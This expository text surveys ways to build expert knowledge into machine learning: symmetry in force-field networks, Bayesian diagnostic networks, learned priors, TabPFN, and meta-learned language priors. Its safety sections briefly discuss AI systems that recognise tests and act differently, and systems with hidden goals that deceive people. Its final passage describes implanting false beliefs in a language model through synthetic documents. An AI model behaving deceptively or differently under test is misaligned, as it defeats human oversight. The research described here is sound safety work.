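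How accurately a network learns a symmetry depends on how well the training data covers it. In Wang's tests with rotations missing from the training data, even the best ordinary network violated the symmetry by a third of the output's size. AllScAIP did far better after training on 102 million molecules. When Qu and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match in direction, compared with 0.68 for an untrained version.

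A cosine of 0.9999 still corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees. On the stricter score in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotational symmetry reach at least 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while PET and AllScAIP score close to zero. Removing the last errors by augmentation takes many copies, because the error from random rotations shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many.

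Such small errors can change the outcome of a simulation. In one crystal form of titanium, the forces on every atom cancel by symmetry, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network predicts forces of exactly zero, so the crystal stays as it is. PET predicts slightly asymmetric forces, which push the crystal into a different, more stable form. That may be the more useful result, but it can cause problems in software that relies on the original symmetry.

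Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures and measured how many kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å. The share was 70 per cent when forces were computed from the energy, but only 16 per cent when the network predicted them directly. Averaging the direct predictions over many rotations and mirror images raised the share to 77 per cent, but this requires running the network once for each orientation.

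## How structured Bayesian models hold expert knowledge

A Bayesian network keeps expert knowledge in separate, labelled places. It consists of named variables, arrows that usually run from causes to effects, and a table for each variable with its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Training can change the numbers in the tables, but each number remains the probability of the same event under the same conditions. In most of the networks described so far, training mixes the expert's knowledge with everything else in the weights, and nobody can identify it afterwards.

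### A network for diagnosis

A small network might have three variables: a disease D and the results A and B of two tests. Arrows run from D to A and from D to B. The disease affects 1 per cent of people. Each test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of those who don't. The probability of any combination is the product of one entry from each table:

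P(D, A, B) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(B | D).

Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. After one positive test, the probability of disease is therefore 90/585, or 15.4 per cent. About 81 of the ill people and 25 of the healthy ones would test positive again, so a second positive test raises the probability to 76.6 per cent.

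In a specialist clinic, perhaps 10 per cent of patients have the disease. Changing only the prevalence entry to match raises the probability of disease after one positive test from 15.4 to 66.7 per cent. A neural network trained to predict the disease from test results has no such entry. An engineer could rescale its output for the clinic, but only if its original probabilities were accurate. The same tables can also be used to answer questions the model's builders didn't plan for. For example, at the original prevalence, a patient with one positive test has an 18.1 per cent chance of testing positive on the other.

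The expert supplies the variables, the arrows and a first version of the tables. Leaving out an arrow also records expert knowledge. Here, the missing arrow between A and B means that among people with the same disease status, the result of one test does not help predict the result of the other. With ten such tests, this assumption means the network needs only 21 numbers, while a single table of every combination would need 2,047.

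Data then update the entries. Suppose the expert is as sure of the false-alarm rate as if they had seen five positive results among 100 healthy people. If a hospital tests another 400 healthy people and gets 40 positive results, the new entry is (5 + 40)/(100 + 400), or 9 per cent. This is the same kind of weighted mean as in the rolling mill. The probability of disease after one positive test drops to 9.2 per cent, and a doctor can trace the change to a single entry. But if the expert sets an entry to exactly zero, it becomes a hard constraint that no amount of data can change, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero every time.

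### Recognising shapes from few examples

In *Supervised Learning with Background Knowledge* (2020), Chen, Choi and Darwiche measured how much such knowledge can help. They drew rectangles and seven-segment digits, like those on a digital clock, in 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white images and added noise. Their Bayesian network for rectangles has variables for the position of the upper-left corner, the height and the width. These determine which rows and columns the rectangle covers, and so which pixels should be black.

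Many table entries follow from geometry. A rectangle that starts in the third row can't be nine pixels high, so the entry for that combination is zero. The rectangle's starting row and height determine whether it covers row 5, so those entries are all zero or one. The network has to learn only the remaining entries from data, such as how often noise changes a pixel.

To use the Bayesian network as a classifier, Chen and colleagues compiled it into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that turns the pixels into a probability for each answer. Gradient descent can tune the circuit's unknown entries just as it tunes a neural network's weights. Chen and colleagues compared this circuit with one that had the same arrows but none of the known entries, and with a small convolutional network. The table gives each model's accuracy on digits, in per cent, for the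 best of five runs.

| Training images | Arrows only | Arrows and known entries | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.7 | 72.1 | 30.3 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 96.4 | 29.2 |
| 250 | 23.6 | 98.6 | 78.8 |
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| 8,000 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |

With 50 training images, the circuit with known entries was about as accurate as the convolutional network with 1,000. The result for 25 images is less reliable because accuracy varied widely between runs. With the arrows alone, the circuit did worse than the convolutional network at every training set size. It had 48,141 numbers to learn, compared with 275 when it was also given the known entries and 2,802 for the convolutional network.

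The circuit was also more accurate than the convolutional network when the noise changed. Chen and colleagues trained the classifiers on images in which stray black pixels came in horizontal pairs, then tested them on images with vertical pairs. The circuit with known entries told tall rectangles from wide ones 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent for the convolutional network. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The circuit probably did better because the Bayesian network treats the noise in each pixel as independent. That assumption is false for paired pixels, but here it kept the model from learning the direction of the pairs, which changed in the test images.

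The task strongly favoured the Bayesian network. Its background knowledge described exactly how the clean shapes had been drawn, even specifying that every digit was seven pixels high and four wide. Nobody has such a description of handwriting or tumours. The convolutional network was given none of this knowledge, even indirectly. A Bayesian network can generate any number of artificial images, and engineers can copy its prior into a neural network by training on them. A convolutional network trained this way would have been a stronger competitor. The experiment shows how much correct and nearly complete knowledge helps when data are scarce, but it gives little evidence about the partial knowledge that experts usually have.

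### Missing variables and costly sums

The diagnostic network can greatly overstate the chance of disease if the tests share a source of error. Suppose 4 per cent of healthy people carry a harmless antibody that makes both tests positive, and other false positives bring the rate for each test to the same 5 per cent as before. The entries in the tables are still correct, and one positive test still means a 15.4 per cent chance of disease. But two positive tests now mean a 16.9 per cent chance, not 76.6 per cent, because most healthy people who test positive once have the antibody and will test positive again.

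A doctor who suspects the problem can check how often both tests are positive in healthy people. The model predicts 0.25 per cent, but the real figure is 4 per cent. Adding the antibody as a variable, with arrows to both tests, corrects the answer. The readable structure makes this repair easy once somebody has thought of the antibody. Like a concept bottleneck, the model can only use variables that people have named, and it does not flag missing ones.

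Computation is another limit. To answer a question exactly, a computer has to add up the probabilities of every combination of the variables that the question doesn't mention. With 40 such yes-or-no variables, there are about a trillion combinations. Software can often take shortcuts where variables have few connections, but not always. Chen and colleagues could compile circuits for rectangles in images of 30 by 30 pixels, which are tiny by the standards of image recognition, but the circuits were too large to train reliably with their basic method on an ordinary processor.

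Background knowledge also makes the circuits smaller and easier to compile. In the 10-by-10 digit images, the known entries shrank the circuit from 62 million numbers to 2.3 million, because software could delete every branch that multiplies by zero. Without the known entries, the larger circuits would not compile. Chen and colleagues say the two most serious barriers to wider use are getting accurate models and compiling them.

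### Why Bayesian neural networks are harder to read

A Bayesian neural network, with its distribution over weights, might seem to combine an expert's prior with the power of a large network. But its prior concerns weights that have no meaning of their own. Consider a network with two neurons,

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x),

where w₁ is positive and w₂ negative. The first neuron determines the output for positive x and the second for negative x. The mirror rule f(x) = f(−x) therefore holds only if v₁w₁ = −v₂w₂. In the two-parameter curve, an expert could express the rule as a bell curve around zero for a. Here it is a relation between four weights, and no separate bell curve for each of them can express it. Exchanging the two neurons also gives the same function, so even the position of a weight reveals nothing about its role. In a network with millions of weights, an expert has no practical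 way to write down such relations.

Engineers usually give every weight a bell curve around zero, mainly because it is easy to compute with. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, found a way to let a computer work out a more informative prior. The expert writes the rule as a penalty φ(h, x) on network h at input x, of the same kind as the penalties in the loss. The method then updates the usual prior p(w) as if someone had measured φ at a set of unlabelled examples and found it close to zero:

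new prior(w) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ exp(−φ(h_w, xᵢ)² / 2τ²).

The number τ sets how strict the rule is. If a network breaks the rule by 2τ at one example, its probability falls to 13.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If it does so at ten examples, its probability falls to about two billionths. The method approximates the resulting distribution over weights with a multidimensional bell curve that captures the main correlations between them. This curve becomes the prior for ordinary Bayesian training on labelled data.

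Sam and colleagues tested several rules. One was that the network should ignore the background in the 2017 digit images with the misleading grey square. Another was that it should recommend treatment for low blood pressure if an intensive care patient has certain combinations of blood and urine measurements. A third was that it should never predict that the energy of a double pendulum with friction will increase. The table compares the learned prior with the usual one. The score for intensive care is the probability that the network ranks a patient who received treatment above one who did not.

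| Task | Performance, usual prior | Performance, learned prior | Rule violation, usual prior | Rule violation, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (accuracy) | 76.4% | 78.2% | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Intensive care (ranking) | 0.6981 | 0.6983 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum (error, lower is better) | 0.0036 | 0.0041 | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

The prior clearly helped with the digits. On the pendulum, it made the network follow the physics more closely but predict slightly less accurately. Sam and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the 18,000 labelled examples, which already made extra knowledge unnecessary. On hiring data, networks sampled with a prior that favoured equal treatment of Black and White applicants were fairer and no less accurate.

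The medical rule had almost no effect after training. Networks drawn from the learned prior broke it by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.287 for the usual prior. After training on patient records, the violation rose to 0.1619, about the same as without the rule. Sam and colleagues point out that the rule overlaps with the labels, so an ordinary network learns part of it anyway, but the prior evidently did not make the network follow the rest. The prior is a soft constraint, so a hospital that needs a rule followed every time would have to enforce it on the output.

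An earlier version of the work, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, reported that the method beat standard Bayesian neural networks but did only about as well as non-Bayesian approaches. A plain penalty in the loss may therefore work as well when only one network is needed. The learned prior has an advantage when someone needs many networks or can't share the rule itself. Sam and colleagues transferred priors to larger networks, where the priors kept most of their effect, so one hospital could use a prior to pass on a rule derived from private records to another hospital. But the second hospital would receive a long list of means and correlations, and its doctors could not read the rule from it or correct a threshold.

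### Explicit models as a basis for safety

Some AI safety researchers want explicit models because people can check them before a system acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide strong assurance for dangerous systems. Testers may miss a failure, a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently, and widespread use of AI will itself create situations that no test covered. They propose three components instead:

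- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The diagnostic network can serve as a very small world model. Suppose the specification allows a system to recommend treatment only when the probability of disease is above 50 per cent. According to the tables, the probability is 76.6 per cent if both tests are positive, 1.9 per cent if only one is, and 0.01 per cent if neither is. A system that recommends treatment only after two positive tests therefore provably meets the specification. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the antibody exists, 83 per cent of the people the system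 selects for treatment are healthy.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level has no world model, and the next has a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. The third level is a learned collection of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. The fourth is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and the fifth is a model that a computer has proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A Bayesian network checked by doctors would be at the fourth level.

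Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful only if someone can justify a value for ε, and an expert who has never heard of the antibody would choose one that is far too low.

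They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but not evidence that it will be accurate. Another reply is that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can plan reliably, so if dangerous systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. But a system could plan with a model spread through its weights, which would not help anyone who needs to read that model.

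People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may face a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This avoids predicting what the person will do, but a wide range could rule out many useful actions by the system. Their proposal for a medical diagnosis system shows how large the modelling task is, since it requires one model of human physiology and disease and another of environmental causes.

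### Scientist AI

Since experts can't write such large models by hand, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed that a machine should generate them. Their design, Scientist AI, appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about cause and effect, written as logical statements, and gives each one a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions, but has no goals and takes no actions. In symbols, the answer to question X is

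P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data),

where T runs over the theories. A theory's probability is proportional to its prior times the probability that it gives to the data. The prior halves with every additional bit needed to write the theory down, so if two theories explain the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, it counts for about a thousandth as much.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. Ordinary training could settle on the theory that predicts no harm. Averaging the two gives a 45 per cent chance, which is enough for a cautious system to block the action.

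A structured Bayesian model places its probability distribution over causal theories, rather than over weights as a Bayesian neural network does, so people could read the theories and argue about them. Bengio and colleagues also expect this approach to need less data, because the rules of a system are often much simpler than the answers that follow from them. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network, which can be trained on any number of games generated from those rules.

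The answers would be less readable than the theories. Adding up all the theories exactly would take far too much computation, so the inference machine is a neural network trained to approximate the sum. According to the 2025 paper, the network's answers will generally remain uninterpretable, even if users can ask for the leading explanations. The paper also says that training might miss good theories, and that researchers had used the underlying methods only on short theories in specific domains.

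Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, a separate process labels the source material to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". The Predictor can then treat a lie or a boast as a fact about the speaker to be explained, instead of learning to imitate it. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, much as a proof sketch can make a theorem more believable. Users can read these statements. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too far.

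The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail, because such harm would require many coordinated errors. If it took 50 independent underestimates of danger, each with an even chance of occurring, all 50 would occur together about once in 10¹⁵ cases. In a real network, a shared cause could make this combination far more likely, as the antibody did with false alarms. The argument therefore assumes that harmful patterns are rare among the possible Predictors and that nothing in training systematically favours them.

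Bengio and colleagues say they have specified what the labelling process must achieve but have no completed algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that their proof does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and that it measures safety against the best probabilities obtainable from the data, not against the truth. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them.

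Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions could cause harm. The 2025 paper already proposed a guardrail as a first step, made by further training an existing model, with stronger guarantees expected only from a system trained from scratch.

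### Doubts about scale

Even some people who have worked on Bayesian machine learning are sceptical of it. One complaint is that Bayesian versions of deep learning tend to lag several years behind the state of the art, because many need much more computation or don't work with the largest models. Some approximations need less computation, but they have their own drawbacks. Hand-made models and simple probability distributions also seem too limited for something as complex and inconsistent as human values.

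Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need a distribution over billions of weights, and it does most of the heavy computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question. It is still unknown whether this works at the size of today's leading models, despite the proof and the funding.

Sceptics also expect advanced AI to be a patchwork of many neural networks, which might not handle probabilities correctly as a whole even if each network did. This is a serious objection to making an entire system Bayesian, but a weaker one to adding a separate guardrail. Dalrymple and colleagues require only that the verifier can check the system's outputs against the world model, so the system itself can remain unreadable. The hard part is then building a world model good enough to judge the actions of a very capable system.

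The most important doubt is that a system with hidden goals could use accurate probabilities to deceive people, so good estimates of uncertainty don't by themselves make it safe. The approach in the 2026 paper is meant to address this directly by removing the training pressures that would create such goals. But the paper's argument covers only the Predictor, not an agent that someone builds around it.

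One small experiment combined a Bayesian network for abstract reasoning with neural networks for perception, aiming to get the advantages of both. The hybrids were hard to train reliably and not much easier to interpret than an ordinary neural network. The project tried only two ways of joining the parts, so it is weak evidence against the idea. It does point to a difficulty also seen in concept bottleneck leakage, where a unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. In Scientist AI, neural networks would both propose the readable theories and calculate the answers, so users would need evidence that the answers follow from the theories they are shown.

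## Training a neural network to imitate a Bayesian prior

Exact answers from a Bayesian model often require sums that are too large to compute. If experts can write their prior as a program that generates examples, a neural network can learn to approximate the answers without anyone working out the sums:

1. The program draws a random task from the prior, such as a coin with an unknown bias.
2. It generates data for that task and hides some of the answers.
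3. The network sees the rest of the data and predicts the hidden answers. Gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the logarithmic loss.
4. The process starts again with a new task, often millions of times.

Training a network to imitate a Bayesian prior is a form of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes a real dataset as input and returns predictions.

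### Why the network learns the Bayesian answer

Suppose the program draws each coin's probability of heads evenly between 0 and 1 and tosses the coin five times. The network sees four tosses and predicts the fifth. Out of a million coins, about 200,000 show three heads in the first four tosses, and about 133,000 of those land heads on the fifth. If r is the share that land heads and q is the network's prediction for these coins, the average loss on them is

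−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

Its slope, −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = r, so training pushes the prediction towards 0.667.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. With a Beta(α, β) prior on the probability of heads, the prediction after h heads in n tosses is (α + h)/(α + β + n). For 3 heads in 4 tosses, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 4/6, or 0.667. An expert who believes that most coins are nearly fair might choose Beta(10, 10), which gives 13/24, or 0.542. To teach the network this answer, the expert only has to change the program so that it draws each training coin's probability of heads from Beta(10, 10).

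*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, which also uses coins as its example, writes the expected loss as

L(θ) = E_τ E_x Σ_t −log π_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where τ is a task drawn from the prior, x is a sequence from that task, and π_θ is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the next item. The argument about coins applies separately to every possible history. The loss is therefore lowest when each prediction equals the average over all tasks, weighted by their posterior probability given the data D:

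p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, τ) p(τ | D) dτ.

This assumes that the network can represent these predictions and that training finds the minimum. Rare histories also have little influence on the loss. With coins from Beta(10, 10), only about one in 6,900 series of 20 tosses is all heads, so training seldom corrects the network's prediction for that case, which should be 0.75. If the program never generates a certain kind of data, the loss doesn't constrain the network's answers for it at all.

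### Learning from invented tables

A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, is trained to approximate Bayesian predictions. *TabClustPFN* (2026) describes its three parts as a prior over tasks, a transformer, and a training objective that brings the network's predictions close to the Bayesian ones. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN's original prior mixed random causal models with random Bayesian neural networks.

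Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the program that generates artificial tables for the current version. The program chooses the numbers of rows and columns and draws a random graph of causes and effects. It fills in the variables that have no causes, then works through the graph, computing each remaining variable from its causes and some random noise. Finally, it selects some variables as inputs and one as the answer, and processes the result to look more like real data. The graphs resemble those of Bayesian networks, but the expert specifies how to draw a graph instead of drawing a particular one.

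Developers can add knowledge by changing this program. TabPFN-2.5 handled rapid oscillations poorly, so the developers improved the program's sine functions, and TabPFN-3 performs well across the full range of frequencies. They also added relationships in space and time, and tasks in which the test rows differ systematically from the training rows. All of this knowledge is about tables in general rather than a particular subject such as medicine.

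The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, handles up to a million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. In Prior Labs' comparison on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, it beat every other model that made predictions in a single pass. It outperformed tuned gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method for tables, in more than 80 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, and a large ensemble of models tuned for four hours in 56 per cent. A version that uses more computation on each prediction raised these rates to more than 93 and 69 per cent.

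Other developers have used the same approach. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets from causal models, while Amazon's Mitra also used collections of decision trees to generate data. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that a wider mix of synthetic data had put Amazon's new version ahead of all other single models on TabArena. The choice of prior therefore still matters, even among networks trained on huge numbers of synthetic datasets.

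A network trained on synthetic data can't have memorised the events it forecasts, which is another advantage of this kind of training. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, used TabFM to forecast changes in companies' earnings. TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based models and a language model fine-tuned for the task, although some of the tree-based models were faster.

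The Bayesian argument guarantees good predictions only for data that resemble draws from the program. If real coins have evenly spread biases but the training coins came from Beta(10, 10), the network predicts heads with probability 0.542 in cases where 66.7 per cent of coins land heads. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* warns that a similar mismatch between synthetic tables and real loans can make predictions less accurate and the stated probabilities less reliable. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) links TabPFN's uncertainty estimates closely to its prior. High benchmark scores show that the prior suits many real tables, but engineers still have to test the network on their own problem.

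### A prior over languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) wanted a network that could learn from as few examples as a Bayesian model and also handle real English. Their prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the strings AB, AABB and AAABBB follow the rule "some number of As, then equally many Bs". A program builds the rules from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, repeating a piece (recursion), or making two parts of a string match (synchrony). The prior gives higher probability to rules that need fewer operations.

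TabPFN's weights stay fixed when it receives a new table, but McCoy and Griffiths' network changes its weights to learn a new language. They used model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, to find starting weights from which this learning is fast:

1. Draw a language and copy the current starting weights θ into a temporary network.
2. Train the copy on strings from the language, which gives new weights θ′.
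3. Measure the copy's loss L(θ′) on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original weights: θ ← θ − γ × slope of L(θ′) with respect to θ, where γ is the step size.

They did this for 25,000 languages, using an LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. They then tested it on 56 other languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used for a Bayesian learner in 2022. The network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, and about a tenth as many as the same network with random starting weights. It took at most 5 minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

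Of 10,000 languages drawn from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4 per cent contained only one string, so sampling from it would have given McCoy and Griffiths few useful training tasks. They instead wrote a program with different operations to generate languages. As a result, the network and the Bayesian learner had different priors, and similar scores can't show that the network copied the prior it trained on.

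A better test was to remove operations from the program. Removing recursion made the network need more examples to learn eight languages that depend on it. Removing synchrony made it do worse on eight languages that require both operations. The choice of training languages affected what the network could learn quickly.

The benefits were much smaller in English. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Perplexity was 19.66 with the meta-trained starting weights and 19.75 with random ones, a difference of less than half a per cent that was consistent over 40 runs. With less text, the meta-trained weights often lowered perplexity substantially, depending on the size of the network, and never raised it substantially.

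The network also became slightly better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Its clearest advantage was on sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." On one of the four test sets, the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out such sentences. Its accuracy was then 73.1 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for the ordinary network.

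McCoy and Griffiths also wrongly predicted that practice with synchrony would make the network more sensitive to repeated sentences. The meta-trained network was more sensitive, but removing synchrony from the program made no difference. They conclude that their method reliably transfers the intended bias to formal languages, but that its effects on English are less predictable.

### A prior or a counter?

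Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether a preference for simplicity explains these results. They generated 5,000 formal languages and measured the complexity of each by the number of bits needed to write down its grammar. Some networks saw mostly simple languages during meta-training, and others mostly complex ones. If meta-training copies the prior, the networks that saw complex languages should generalise worse. Instead, both groups learned new languages equally well, and much better than networks with random starting weights.

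Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on one language at a time, reassigning its symbols in every round so that the network had to relearn the pattern. Languages that need some form of counting or a growing memory, such as the one made up of AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, helped as much as the collection of 5,000. Languages that a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise gave no consistent benefit. A Bayesian learner whose prior puts all its probability on one language could never learn another, so the benefit of training on a single language is hard to explain if the network has copied the prior.

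Goodale and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar network with a simpler memory. Earlier work had found that LSTMs can count symbols in ways that GRUs cannot. Meta-training on the same data gave the GRUs no benefit. Goodale and colleagues infer that meta-training leaves useful mechanisms, such as counters, in the starting weights, and that the network reuses them for new languages.

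The evidence against a copied preference for simplicity is fairly strong, although their "complex" condition favoured medium complexity and they tested only nine target languages. The evidence for counters is indirect, because they did not inspect the networks' hidden layers and GRUs differ from LSTMs in more than the ability to count. Their explanation does fit McCoy and Griffiths' removal experiments, because a counter is also less useful to a network when the programs lack recursion.

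### Starting weights and early stopping

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that MAML does not give the network a prior. A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every hypothesis and keeps influencing the answer as long as the data stay the same. MAML provides a single set of starting weights, and nothing in the loss keeps the network near them.

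Suppose a model has one parameter q, the probability of heads, which starts at 0.5. After three heads in four tosses, gradient descent on the average squared error moves q towards 0.75. With a step size of 1/12, q is 0.542 after one step, which is exactly the posterior mean under a Beta(10, 10) prior. But q is 0.576 after two steps and 0.710 after ten, and it continues towards 0.75. Stopping after one step therefore has the same effect as the prior, but only for four tosses. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the posterior mean is 0.738, and gradient descent takes about 17 steps to reach it.

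McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on how much data there was. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, though the effect was small where most test strings had already appeared in training. A theoretical result from 2018 connects MAML with Bayesian priors, but Well and colleagues point out that it relies on assumptions, such as linear regression, that don't hold here.

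They also criticise the original score, which is based on only the 25 most frequent strings. The table shows their results for the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. The last column gives the largest number of As for which the network correctly predicted where the string ends.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Original score (maximum 1) | Most As with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
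| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it works for any length. The network's limit stayed between 38 and 51 As, even with 100 times as much data, which is strong evidence that it did not learn the rule. But it did more than memorise the examples, since it continued the pattern to 51 As after seeing at most four. An imprecise counter already present in the starting weights would explain both results, but Well and colleagues did not look for one.

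The failure on long strings hardly affects ordinary prediction, because only about one string in five million has more than 38 As. But after training on 1,000 strings, the network's average loss on this language was 0.306, compared with a best possible loss of 0.273, so its probabilities for common strings were also less accurate than they could have been.

The dispute is partly about words. McCoy and Griffiths acknowledged that MAML changes only the starting weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that these weights must encode the inductive bias, because they are the only difference between a MAML-trained network and an ordinary one. This inference is reasonable, but encoding an inductive bias doesn't make the starting weights a prior, and the experiments suggest that they don't closely imitate one.

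Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't show that such networks can learn English rapidly. The tiny improvement on the full 8.6 million words supports this objection, but the larger gains with less text count somewhat against it. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of Well and colleagues' comment but do not appear to have published a reply to either comment.

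### Learning a prior over weights

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, February 2026) presents a method that learns a prior probability distribution over a network's weights from a family of datasets that follow the same kind of function. Experts can hardly write such a prior by hand, but they may be able to supply the datasets.

If every dataset in the family comes from a function that obeys the mirror rule, a suitable prior for the earlier two-neuron network, v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x), would keep w₁ very close to 1 and w₂ very close to −1. It would also make v₁ and v₂ vary together so that they stay nearly equal. Almost every network drawn from this prior would then compute something close to v|x|, which is symmetric. Rochussen and Fortuin's prior can express the link between v₁ and v₂ because it includes correlations between weights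 that lead into the same neuron, and v₁ and v₂ both lead into the output neuron.

For each dataset, the method works through the network one layer at a time. A small helper network turns every example into a target value for each neuron in the layer, along with a noise level that sets how much the target counts. Ordinary Bayesian linear regression then gives the exact posterior for the layer's weights, given these targets and the weights already drawn for earlier layers. The method draws the layer's weights from this posterior before moving to the next layer. The posterior for the whole network is still approximate, because the helper networks have to learn which targets to produce.

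Training adjusts the prior and the helper networks together. The objective rewards accurate predictions of held-out answers, and adds the usual measure of how well an approximate posterior explains the observed data while staying close to the prior. Rochussen and Fortuin prove that, as the number of datasets approaches infinity, this objective directly favours accurate posteriors, good predictions and a prior that matches the process that generated the data.

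A prior learned from only a few datasets can overfit them. Rochussen and Fortuin address this by learning the prior for some weights and giving the rest, such as those in the last layer, a standard bell-curve prior. This is harder in a network like TabPFN, where the same weights hold the prior and carry out the inference. Separating the prior from the inference also lets people draw networks from the learned prior and plot their functions before using any new data. An expert could then reject a prior that produces impossible curves.

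## Teaching facts to a language model through written documents

Much expert knowledge exists only as prose, in textbooks, clinical guidelines and incident reports, rather than as equations, symmetries or programs that generate examples. A language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues, can take in this prose directly. An expert can state a claim in the prompt, the text the model receives along with a question. An engineer can also edit selected weights to store the claim, or train the model further on generated documents that treat it as true, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

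*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods by using each to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. False claims make a clear test because, if the model previously answered correctly, a method that works has to change its answer.

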